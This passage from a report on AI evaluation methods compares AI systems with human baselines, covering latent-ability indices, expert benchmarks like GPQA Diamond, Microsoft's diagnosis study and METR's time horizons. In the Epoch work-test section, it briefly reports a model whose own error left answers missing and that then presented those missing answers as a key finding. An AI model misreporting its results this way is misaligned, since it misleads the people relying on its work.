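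People's positions on these axes are much less certain. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score. The analysis had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of axes.

The Lab therefore added two priors, which are assumptions built into the analysis before the data are used. The first put the human tiers in a fixed order. For example, a Domain Expert had to be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. With only this prior, two competing sets of axes remained. The second prior made it likely, but not certain, that each new model in a family improves on the one before. With both priors, all ten runs produced the same axes.

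The ten runs still produced different estimates for people. Compared with the other six, four runs placed the nine human tiers on average 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities, 1.58 units higher on Legacy QA and 0.71 units higher on Fluid Intelligence. Both sets of estimates fitted the scores equally well. This is another form of the identification problem described earlier. Scores can determine the positions of models relative to one another while providing little information about how far the whole human group is above or below them. The projected dates depend on which set of estimates is right.

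| Axis | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Models have passed every tier | Almost the same |
| Agentic Capabilities | Skilled Generalist around the end of August 2026, Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 | Models pass every tier soon |
| Fluid Intelligence | Average Human probably passed, Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 | Best models still below Average Human |

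The Lab made no forecast for Legacy QA because nobody had run its main benchmarks on recent models. Even within the six runs, the 95% intervals around the other dates extend for several more years.

Each run started from a different point and settled on one of two answers, so a 6-to-4 split mainly reflects how easy each answer was to find, not how likely it is. When both fit equally well, there is little reason to prefer the dates that most runs gave.

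Some tiers also have no scores on the benchmarks that matter most for their position. The Lab's list of human baselines has no Domain Expert or Top Performer scores on ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, a test of visual physics. These three benchmarks define Fluid Intelligence, so the experts' position on that axis must come largely from the rule that they are at least as good as Skilled Generalists. The rule sets no upper limit, and a chemist with a PhD may be no better at visual puzzles than any other graduate. The gap is wider for Agentic Capabilities, where no human tier has a score on any of the three defining benchmarks. The Lab acknowledges that people's position on this axis rests on a handful of measurements.

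The science results have more data behind them. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of knowledge about dangerous chemicals, the scores were 80.9% and 43.3%. But every model since 2023 ranks above every human tier on this axis, including committees of experts, and few people would say that the models of 2023 were better scientists than a committee of specialists. The Lab more sensibly interprets these benchmarks as rewarding breadth of recall across a whole field.

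Adding axes relaxes the invariance assumption but does not remove it. A benchmark must still be equally difficult for people and models with the same four abilities, and it must draw on those abilities in the same proportions. If people solved a chemistry question by reasoning from principles while a model recalled the answer, the proportions would differ, and no position on the four axes would describe both correctly. To check this, the Lab would have had to estimate difficulty and proportions separately for people, which it could hardly have done with so few human scores.

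### Scoring models with pupils' item parameters

Large school assessments can overcome the shortage of human data. Thousands of pupils answer the same items, so researchers can estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination precisely. The PATCH study scores language models with item parameters estimated on pupils. This places a model's ability on the pupils' scale, where researchers can compare it directly with the pupils' average. The method doesn't require a population of models, so researchers can use it to score a single one.

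In exchange, it makes a strong assumption, namely that every item has the same difficulty and discrimination for the model as for pupils. The three-item example shows what can happen otherwise. If we score the AI systems there, which all have an ability of 0, with the difficulties for people, we get:

| Items on the test | AI systems' expected total | Ability, using difficulties for people |
|---|---|---|
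| All three | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 only | 1.23 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 only | 0.77 | −1 |

The same AI systems appear average, well above average or well below it, depending on which items the test includes. Item response theory is supposed to prevent this by correcting for how hard the items are, but it fails here because it uses the wrong difficulties.

With item-level answers, researchers can check whether a pupil of the same estimated ability as the model could plausibly have produced its pattern of right and wrong answers. The Lab's studies could not include this check because they used only averages. Even this check would not detect a test on which every item was easier for models by the same amount.

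### Calibrating scales to the world population

Schoolchildren are also a narrow standard for "human level". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose measuring an item's difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. They start with published results from tests such as the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, leaving out items that need pictures. A language model then uses written rubrics to rate each item's demands on 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

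The next step converts success in the sample into success in the world. Romero and colleagues give a language model the item, the observed success rate and a description of the people who took the test. They ask it to estimate the rate for the whole world population, allowing for things like age, schooling and how much adults forget. The item's level is then

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the estimated share of the world's people who would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. Rubric levels need not match these steps, so Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each ability. If 4% of people can solve items that the rubric puts at level 2, for example, the base is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 and 4% is one in 25.

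A model then gets a level for each ability instead of a single score, so it can be rated strong on recall and weaker on reasoning. In the results, current AI ranks higher on knowledge than on other abilities, relative to people. The scale also stays the same when companies release new models, whereas the difficulties in Epoch AI's index can shift because they are derived from the models themselves.

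An obvious concern is that a language model estimates human performance, and we saw in the previous section that models are poor at guessing which questions students will find hard. The task here is easier because the model starts from a real success rate and only has to adjust it. Romero and colleagues tested this by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the questions mostly kept their order of difficulty. But the test doesn't show whether the estimates are right for people whom none of the samples represent, such as older adults who never finished school.

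The top of the scale is especially uncertain. At level 5 with a base of 10, only one person in 100,000 would succeed, so a sample of 5,000 pupils would most likely contain nobody who could. Yet the highest levels matter most for comparing the strongest AI systems with people.

Placing models on the scale requires the further assumption that items at the same level are equally hard for a given model, at least when they test the same ability. Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that difficulty works differently for people and AI. They answer that the errors of the two are correlated when difficulty is measured well, citing results on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, and METR's finding that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. This evidence gives some support, but the weak correlations on real exams in the previous section suggest that the pattern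 is much weaker for ordinary test questions. A correlation also isn't enough to give the levels the same meaning for both groups. If models could solve every knowledge item up to level 4 because they had read the answers, their failures would still start at the harder levels, as people's do. But a knowledge level of 4 would not imply the other skills we would expect from a person who knew that much.

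## What a claim to exceed expert performance rests on

A claim that an AI system "outperforms doctors" requires only two accuracy figures on the same items, one for the system and one for the doctors, not a shared scale of ability. Anyone with access to the system can usually check its figure by running it again. The doctors' figure is harder to check because it depends on which doctors took the test and what rules they worked under.

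### The people behind the human score

Comparisons often use whichever people were easy to recruit. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six chatbots averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for humans. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the tests, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, along with some university staff and 180 online workers. The chatbots therefore outscored a mostly young student sample, but we can't infer from this how they would compare with experienced counsellors.

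Testing more experts gives a more precise average for the kind of expert tested, but it doesn't show how other kinds of experts would score. Suppose the scores of individual experts of one kind have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of three experts will then typically be about 9 points away from the average of all experts of that kind, and the average of 21 will be about 3 points away.

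A claim to exceed expert performance also depends on whether the model has to beat the average expert or the best one. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 70% beats the average expert but scores lower than about one in six experts.

Pay matters because it affects effort. Someone who earns a flat fee for finishing a test has little reason to keep thinking hard through a long one. If one person in ten answers a four-option test at random and the others score 80%, the average falls to 74.5%. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about images, used eight attention checks to guard against this. Of its 100 online participants, 84 passed all eight, and nobody included failed more than two.

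### Time, tools and attempts

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the testing conditions matter. They took 960 items from ten benchmarks and cut each to two answer options. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either both before and after the image or only after it. A smaller group answered 192 of the items with all the original options.

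| Time with the image | Question first appears | All 960 items, two options | 192 items, two options | Same 192 items, original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the people in the top row and only 6 beat those in the bottom row. An 80-millisecond glimpse isn't a fair test of human ability, so the full range overstates the problem. But even among people with unlimited time, those who saw the question first scored 5 points higher.

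The answer format had a larger effect. Restoring the original options lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points and models' accuracy by 18 to 26. A study that gave one side fewer options could produce a large lead from that difference alone.

The tools people are given can affect their scores even more. The benchmark V\* asks about small details in large images, and its published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% on a sample of its items, even with unlimited time and only two options. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to make out on their screens. Most of the strong models' wins over people came from V\* and two other benchmarks with this problem. The results on such items partly reflect the models' access to more image detail than people could see.

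Extra attempts help whichever side gets them. If a test-taker has a chance p of solving an item, and any correct answer in k independent attempts counts, the chance rises to

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent and one correct attempt were enough, an expert who solves 36% of items in one attempt would solve 74% in three. The real gain would be smaller because people tend to repeat their mistakes. Averaging over attempts gives no such advantage. Schlegel and colleagues ran each chatbot ten times on each test and used the mean.

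Finally, the claim depends on how correct answers are defined. On one of the emotional intelligence tests, the answer key comes from a theory of how emotions arise. A chatbot trained on text about the theory may agree with the key more often than a perceptive person who has not read about it. When answers are essays or designs, the choice of grader matters too. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so using a model to grade both sides could bias a study towards the AI system.

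### What published baselines leave out

Readers can correct for unequal conditions only if they know about them. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to draw up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. Unlike Sühr and colleagues, who want to stop giving AI systems human tests, they recommend better baselines, which would fix unequal conditions but not unequal item difficulties.

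Kang and colleagues' audit of 101 reports on image benchmarks shows how much is missing in one field:

- 52 reports had no human baseline.
- Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it.
- One report stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

Only about a fifth of the reports gave both a human score and the number of people tested. Kang and colleagues stress that they found a gap in documentation, and that the studies themselves may have been careful.

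*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for statistics on human performance and a description of any differences between the test the humans took and the one the model took. If developers have no human baseline, the standard calls for another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

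Microsoft's test, SDBench, turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The test-taker asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper reveals patient information on request. The AI system MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose and debate diagnoses before settling on one.

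Microsoft has published several comparisons with physicians, and the lead depends heavily on the conditions.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard cases, physicians without references | 85% | 20% | 65 |
| 2026, hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| 2026, hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026, typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

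The 2025 physicians were 21 American and British generalists. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Doctors don't normally work like this, so the 2026 study's third row is a fairer test than its second. Textbooks and internet search raised physicians' accuracy in that study by 14 points.

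The physicians with references still worked alone. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and none took part. A closer match for a simulated panel would be a real panel of doctors in the relevant specialties. They would presumably do better than lone generalists, but the study gives no estimate of how much better.

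The table also shows that physicians did 11 points worse on the "very hard" cases than on the emergency cases, while MAI-DxO did 3 points better. The 3-point difference could be chance, and the system's underlying models may have seen some of the published cases in training. Still, the two sets seem to have been about equally hard for the system, so choosing cases that are hard for physicians probably increased its lead over them.

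Rare diseases also appear more often in journal cases than in ordinary practice. Suppose a set of symptoms comes from a common illness in 99 out of 100 patients and from a rare one in the other. A doctor who always diagnoses the common illness would be right 99% of the time in the clinic but score zero on a test made up of the rare cases.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to Microsoft's method. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of existing models by 11 points on average. Сизов reports that much of the improvement in the 2026 study came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that ran MAI-DxO on a weaker model should expect a lower score.

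The study strongly supports reading the score as *accuracy on these items*, because MAI-DxO solved far more of these cases than the generalists did. It gives reasonable support for reading the score as *ability in the domain* if the domain is diagnosing written cases and the comparison is with generalists working alone. The emergency cases strengthen this second reading because the system also led on them, and Microsoft did not choose them for their extreme difficulty.

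The benchmark score does not establish *competence at the job*. The Gatekeeper supplied the simulation's findings in text, but a doctor also has to examine the patient, notice what the patient leaves out and deal with the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could provide more direct evidence.

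The results are of little use for forecasting future ability. The headline score was 85% in 2025 and 83% in 2026, even though the models available to Microsoft had improved between those years. The two versions may differ in their details, and a test on which the system already scores above 80% leaves limited room to measure further progress.

### A science test that no single expert took

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards PhDs wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did non-experts, who had similar training in a different field. The non-experts could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. On the full set of questions, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%.

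AI companies usually report results on a subset, GPQA Diamond. It keeps only questions that the experts could answer, with some allowance for mistakes they later recognised, and that most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection alone widened the gap between the two groups from 31 points to 59 (81.2% for experts against 21.9% for non-experts).

This selection explains why the non-experts scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose three non-experts each have a chance p of answering any question correctly, and we keep only questions that at most one of them got right. Their average score on the questions we keep will be

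p / (1 + 2p)

Pure guessers would score 17%. A score of 21.9% corresponds to p = 0.39, so the non-experts probably knew a fair amount.

The experts' 81.2% is probably too high because the subset favours questions they got right. A new group of experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI in 2024, scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond. The best model's 94.6% is about 13 points above the original experts' score and 25 above the new group's, so here the choice of items makes the model's lead look smaller than it should.

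However, no single person earned the 81.2%. Each expert answered questions in their own field, while the model answered questions in all three. If the questions were split evenly among the fields, we would expect one specialist to score

(81.2 + 21.9 + 21.9) / 3 = 42%

The model leads a panel of the original specialists by 13 points and any one of them by about 53. The larger lead is relevant to a chemist who needs help with a physics question and has nobody to ask, but if the chemist works at a university and can ask a physicist there, the smaller lead is the relevant one.

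Experts on a panel may have to answer questions outside their specialty. An organic chemist, for example, may get a question on a branch of chemistry they last studied as an undergraduate. So a score of 70% or 80% doesn't mean that scientists are wrong a fifth or more of the time about their own research. A model could know each field more broadly than its specialists and still know less than each of them about the topic they work on.

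GPQA Diamond supports a claim about accuracy on its own questions. It also supports a claim about answering closed questions across three sciences, provided the model has not memorised the test questions, which have been public since 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the job of a scientist, who has to find worthwhile questions and rarely gets four possible answers to choose from. Scores can rise only about 5 more points, so the test will provide little information about future models.

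### How large a lead has to be

A large lead is still meaningful even when test items differ in difficulty. If a system solves 83 of 100 cases and the average physician solves 36, the system leads by 47. Removing a case reduces that lead by at most one case, and by that much only if the system solved it and no physician did. To eliminate the lead, one would have to drop at least 47 of the 100 cases, or add at least 47 new ones that physicians always solve and the system always fails.

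The same calculation applies to any lead. On GPQA Diamond, dropping about 13% of the questions could bring the original experts level with the best model. In the earlier three-item example, the two groups were tied, so dropping a single item put one ahead. The larger the lead, the less it depends on which items are chosen, even if the two sides find completely different items hard.

This is the best defence of expert comparisons, but it applies only when both sides work under the same conditions. Access to references raised the scores of Microsoft's physicians by 14 points. Changing the viewing conditions made a difference of up to 24 points on one of Kang and colleagues' benchmarks, and the two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond differed by about 12 points. Unmatched conditions could easily account for a 10-point lead. It is harder to explain a 47-point lead this way, although several such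 differences could add up.

Leaked items also weaken the defence. Suppose MAI-DxO solved 36% of new cases, as the physicians did, and every case that its underlying models had memorised. It would reach 83% if about 73% of the cases had leaked. That is a large share, but the cases were published in a famous journal, so it would be worth comparing the system's accuracy on cases published before and after the models were trained.

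The calculation also covers only mixtures of the cases on the test. A physician's ordinary patients are not drawn from those 304 journal cases, so even a 47-point lead on the test can't guarantee a lead in the clinic.

### A test on actual work

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them some of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on AI data centers. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

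Epoch graded the results against rubrics that list what it expects of an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. In November, Hong reported averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model in that round met the employee standard, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

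A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The failures may also be in the parts that matter most. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

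Small gaps can matter a lot when a piece of work has to meet every requirement. If a rubric has 20 items and a model meets each with 95% probability, independently of the others, its work will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. At 82% per item, that falls to 2%.

In this design, Epoch looks at the work and decides whether it could use it. This largely avoids the problem of measurement invariance, because it doesn't infer competence from test items that predict it in people. It is slow and relies on the graders' judgment, but it tests competence at the job much more directly than an exam does.

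Epoch's 100% mark is a standard, not a measurement of human performance. An employee who had one attempt and could ask nobody for help might also miss some rubric items, so we can't conclude that Claude Fable 5.2 is 18 points behind Epoch's employees. The models Epoch tested worked without the feedback that an employee would normally get, just as Microsoft's physicians worked without their colleagues.

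The choice of tasks also lowered the models' scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once a model can do them makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but a total of zero passes then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

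## How human working time becomes a measure of AI ability

METR, like Epoch AI, gives AI systems practical tasks, but it converts the results into a length of time called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure. It depends on human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task successfully.

### Tasks, times and attempts

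The researchers first chose 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 take people up to 30 seconds each, and seven are eight-hour research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
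| Find and fix a bug in a simulation's input files | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

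METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the AI systems and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. (METR's own staff did the tiny tasks.)

METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it better predicts AI systems' success. In a January 2026 note, METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

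In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could on each task, so each task counts as eight hours long. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each AI system attempted every task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, so a system that completes most of a task gets no credit.

### The curve and a worked example

For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

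log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and log₂(t) rises by one each time t doubles. A computer finds the best-fitting α and β, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks so that the family doesn't dominate the result.

When p = 0.5, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. When p = 0.8, the odds are 4 and the logarithm is 1.386. Solving for t gives

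50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

Take an invented AI system with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and measure time in minutes.

| Human time | 8 minutes | 32 minutes | 128 minutes | 512 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

The system's 50% horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. Tasks therefore need to be about a fifth as long for the system to succeed four times out of five rather than half the time.

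The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope β. If β were 1.2 and α were 8.4, the 50% horizon would still be 128 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be 57. Real gaps are closer to the first case. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. In the paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

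### Human time in place of estimated difficulty

If we call the 50% horizon h, the equation for the curve becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂(h) − log₂(t))

This is close to the two-parameter model from item response theory, with log₂(h) as the ability and log₂(t) as the item difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI system instead of the item. More importantly, METR uses the human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the test-takers' answers.

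Expressing an AI system's ability in outside units, such as human working time, is called capability anchoring. Nguyen and Fithian point to a similar, older idea in education, the Lexile Framework for reading.

Anchoring lets METR estimate the horizon of a single system without a population of models. It also avoids the arbitrary zero point that Epoch AI has to choose for its index. But the method assumes that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. The next section examines this assumption.

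### People's own failures

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, but leaves out failed attempts. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study, only 286 succeeded. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others fail, METR rates it as a two-hour task. METR also dropped any of the tiny tasks that more than one person failed.

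Kwa and colleagues calculated that people would have a horizon of around 90 minutes if they were scored in the same way as AI systems, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The same paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure o3 was already ahead of the people whose times set the scale.

Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, and they give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. The practical reason is that they would have needed many more attempts to estimate how people's success on each task depends on the time they spend. The other is that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Some got bored, were interrupted or lacked the right expertise. The payment scheme also rewarded people for guessing or for giving up early on a hard task and moving to one where they expected to earn more.

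The point about boredom and pay is persuasive, but the one about expertise is weaker, because an AI system that lacks the knowledge for a task is marked as failing it. Leaving out human failures caused by a lack of expertise makes sense if the scale is supposed to describe someone with the right expertise for each task. The standard is then a panel of specialists rather than any one person, as with the experts on GPQA Diamond.

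*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI systems with the human success rates despite the poor incentives. Suppose people complete 30% of the eight-hour tasks they attempt and an AI system completes 40%. The system's 50% horizon is then below eight hours, even though it outperforms the people. The post's comparison suggests that AI systems will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

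Leaving out failures also makes tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, METR rates the task at two hours. But the failed attempt is evidence that the task can take more than six hours. If every hour of work had the same chance of finishing the task, the best estimate of the average time would be the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, here 8 hours.

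This bias makes AI systems' horizons too short. It is probably largest for long tasks, many of which people failed in more than half of their attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

So a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI system is as reliable as a person given five hours. The RE-Bench tasks come closest to that comparison. Their pass mark is the average human score after about eight hours, so roughly half of those people would presumably fail too, and an AI system that passes half the time does about as well as they did.

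### The human times in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks (about 66), METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable human times, for example when too few people succeeded.

The long tasks have the least human data.

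| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks that METR timed people on | 6 | 5 |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, which matter most for the strongest AI systems, but all the growth came from tasks whose human completion times were estimated, probably because measuring them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

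In a March 2026 note, METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of 3 of a task's "true" length, and that about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.7 in 80% of cases. An expert's estimate is therefore somewhat less reliable than one timed attempt and much less reliable than the average of four.

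Estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Kwa and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, for which people had estimated how long each fix would take. METR timed people on four problems estimated to take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes based on the benchmark's estimates, compared with 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks.

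The move to version 1.1 changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Contractors and people who know the project

How long a task takes people also depends on how well they know the project. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's own software projects with outside contractors on some real problems from that project.

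| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with a poor result |
| 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. They were skilled but lacked what Kwa and colleagues call context, the knowledge that experienced employees use and that the task description leaves out. A maintainer may recognise a bug from a similar one last year, know which file to open, and know whether the team would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to find all this out and sometimes has to learn the tools too. Some had to ask what a particular program used in the project was.

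The AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Problem 11 required simple comments in ten files. The maintainer needed less than five minutes, but the AI systems failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the systems failed for different reasons than the contractors did. The systems were familiar with the tools but had trouble working within a large existing project.

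If these ratios held generally, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. This is a rough illustration based on four problems, and the difference should be smaller for METR's regular tasks, which METR designs to require little context.

People spend much of their time getting oriented even when they have no project to learn. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The human time for a short task therefore partly depends on how long its instructions are.

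### What a horizon does not mean

METR's January note, by one of the paper's main authors, says that a common misreading is to treat horizons as precise. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

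Another is to treat a horizon as a *general* measure of AI ability. A follow-up study found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI systems had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the invented system with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, the same curve gives a 98% horizon of less than 90 seconds.

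The curve is unreliable at success rates as high as 99%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost no faulty ones. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks in each range impossible, no system could reach 99% at any length, so every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

Doubling an AI system's horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over. The system may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To predict how much time AI saves, researchers would need to record how long people spend instructing it, waiting for it and checking its work.

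The note also warns against drawing strong conclusions from horizons of months or years. People usually do months of work with colleagues and a manager, while METR's tasks involve no conversation with anyone. So it is unclear whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, or would need the same feedback the person gets.

### Choices that move the result

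In its March note, METR examines how much the results depend on the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a term that penalised steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The slope matters so much because the strongest systems still succeed on many of the longest tasks, so the task length at which they would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest tested. If two curves both show an AI system completing 65% of four-hour tasks but have different slopes, the flatter curve will reach 50% at a longer task length.

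| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 0.8 | 6.8 hours | 2.1 hours |

The flatter curve gives the system a much longer 50% horizon but a much shorter 80% horizon. Very easy tasks strongly affect the slope. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on them, so even a few failures make the fitted curve much flatter. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

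The note also tries several other changes. The last row of the table comes from ErnestScribbler's analysis.

| Change | Models | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Recent models | Up to 35% shorter |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models | 10–15% shorter |
| Correct for random errors in human times | Claude Opus 4.6 | Roughly 25–40% shorter, very uncertain |
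| Take failed human attempts into account | All models | 28–47% longer |

A handful of tasks caused most of the drop in the second row. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four public RE-Bench tasks, and without the public tasks its horizon falls from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the horizon estimate.

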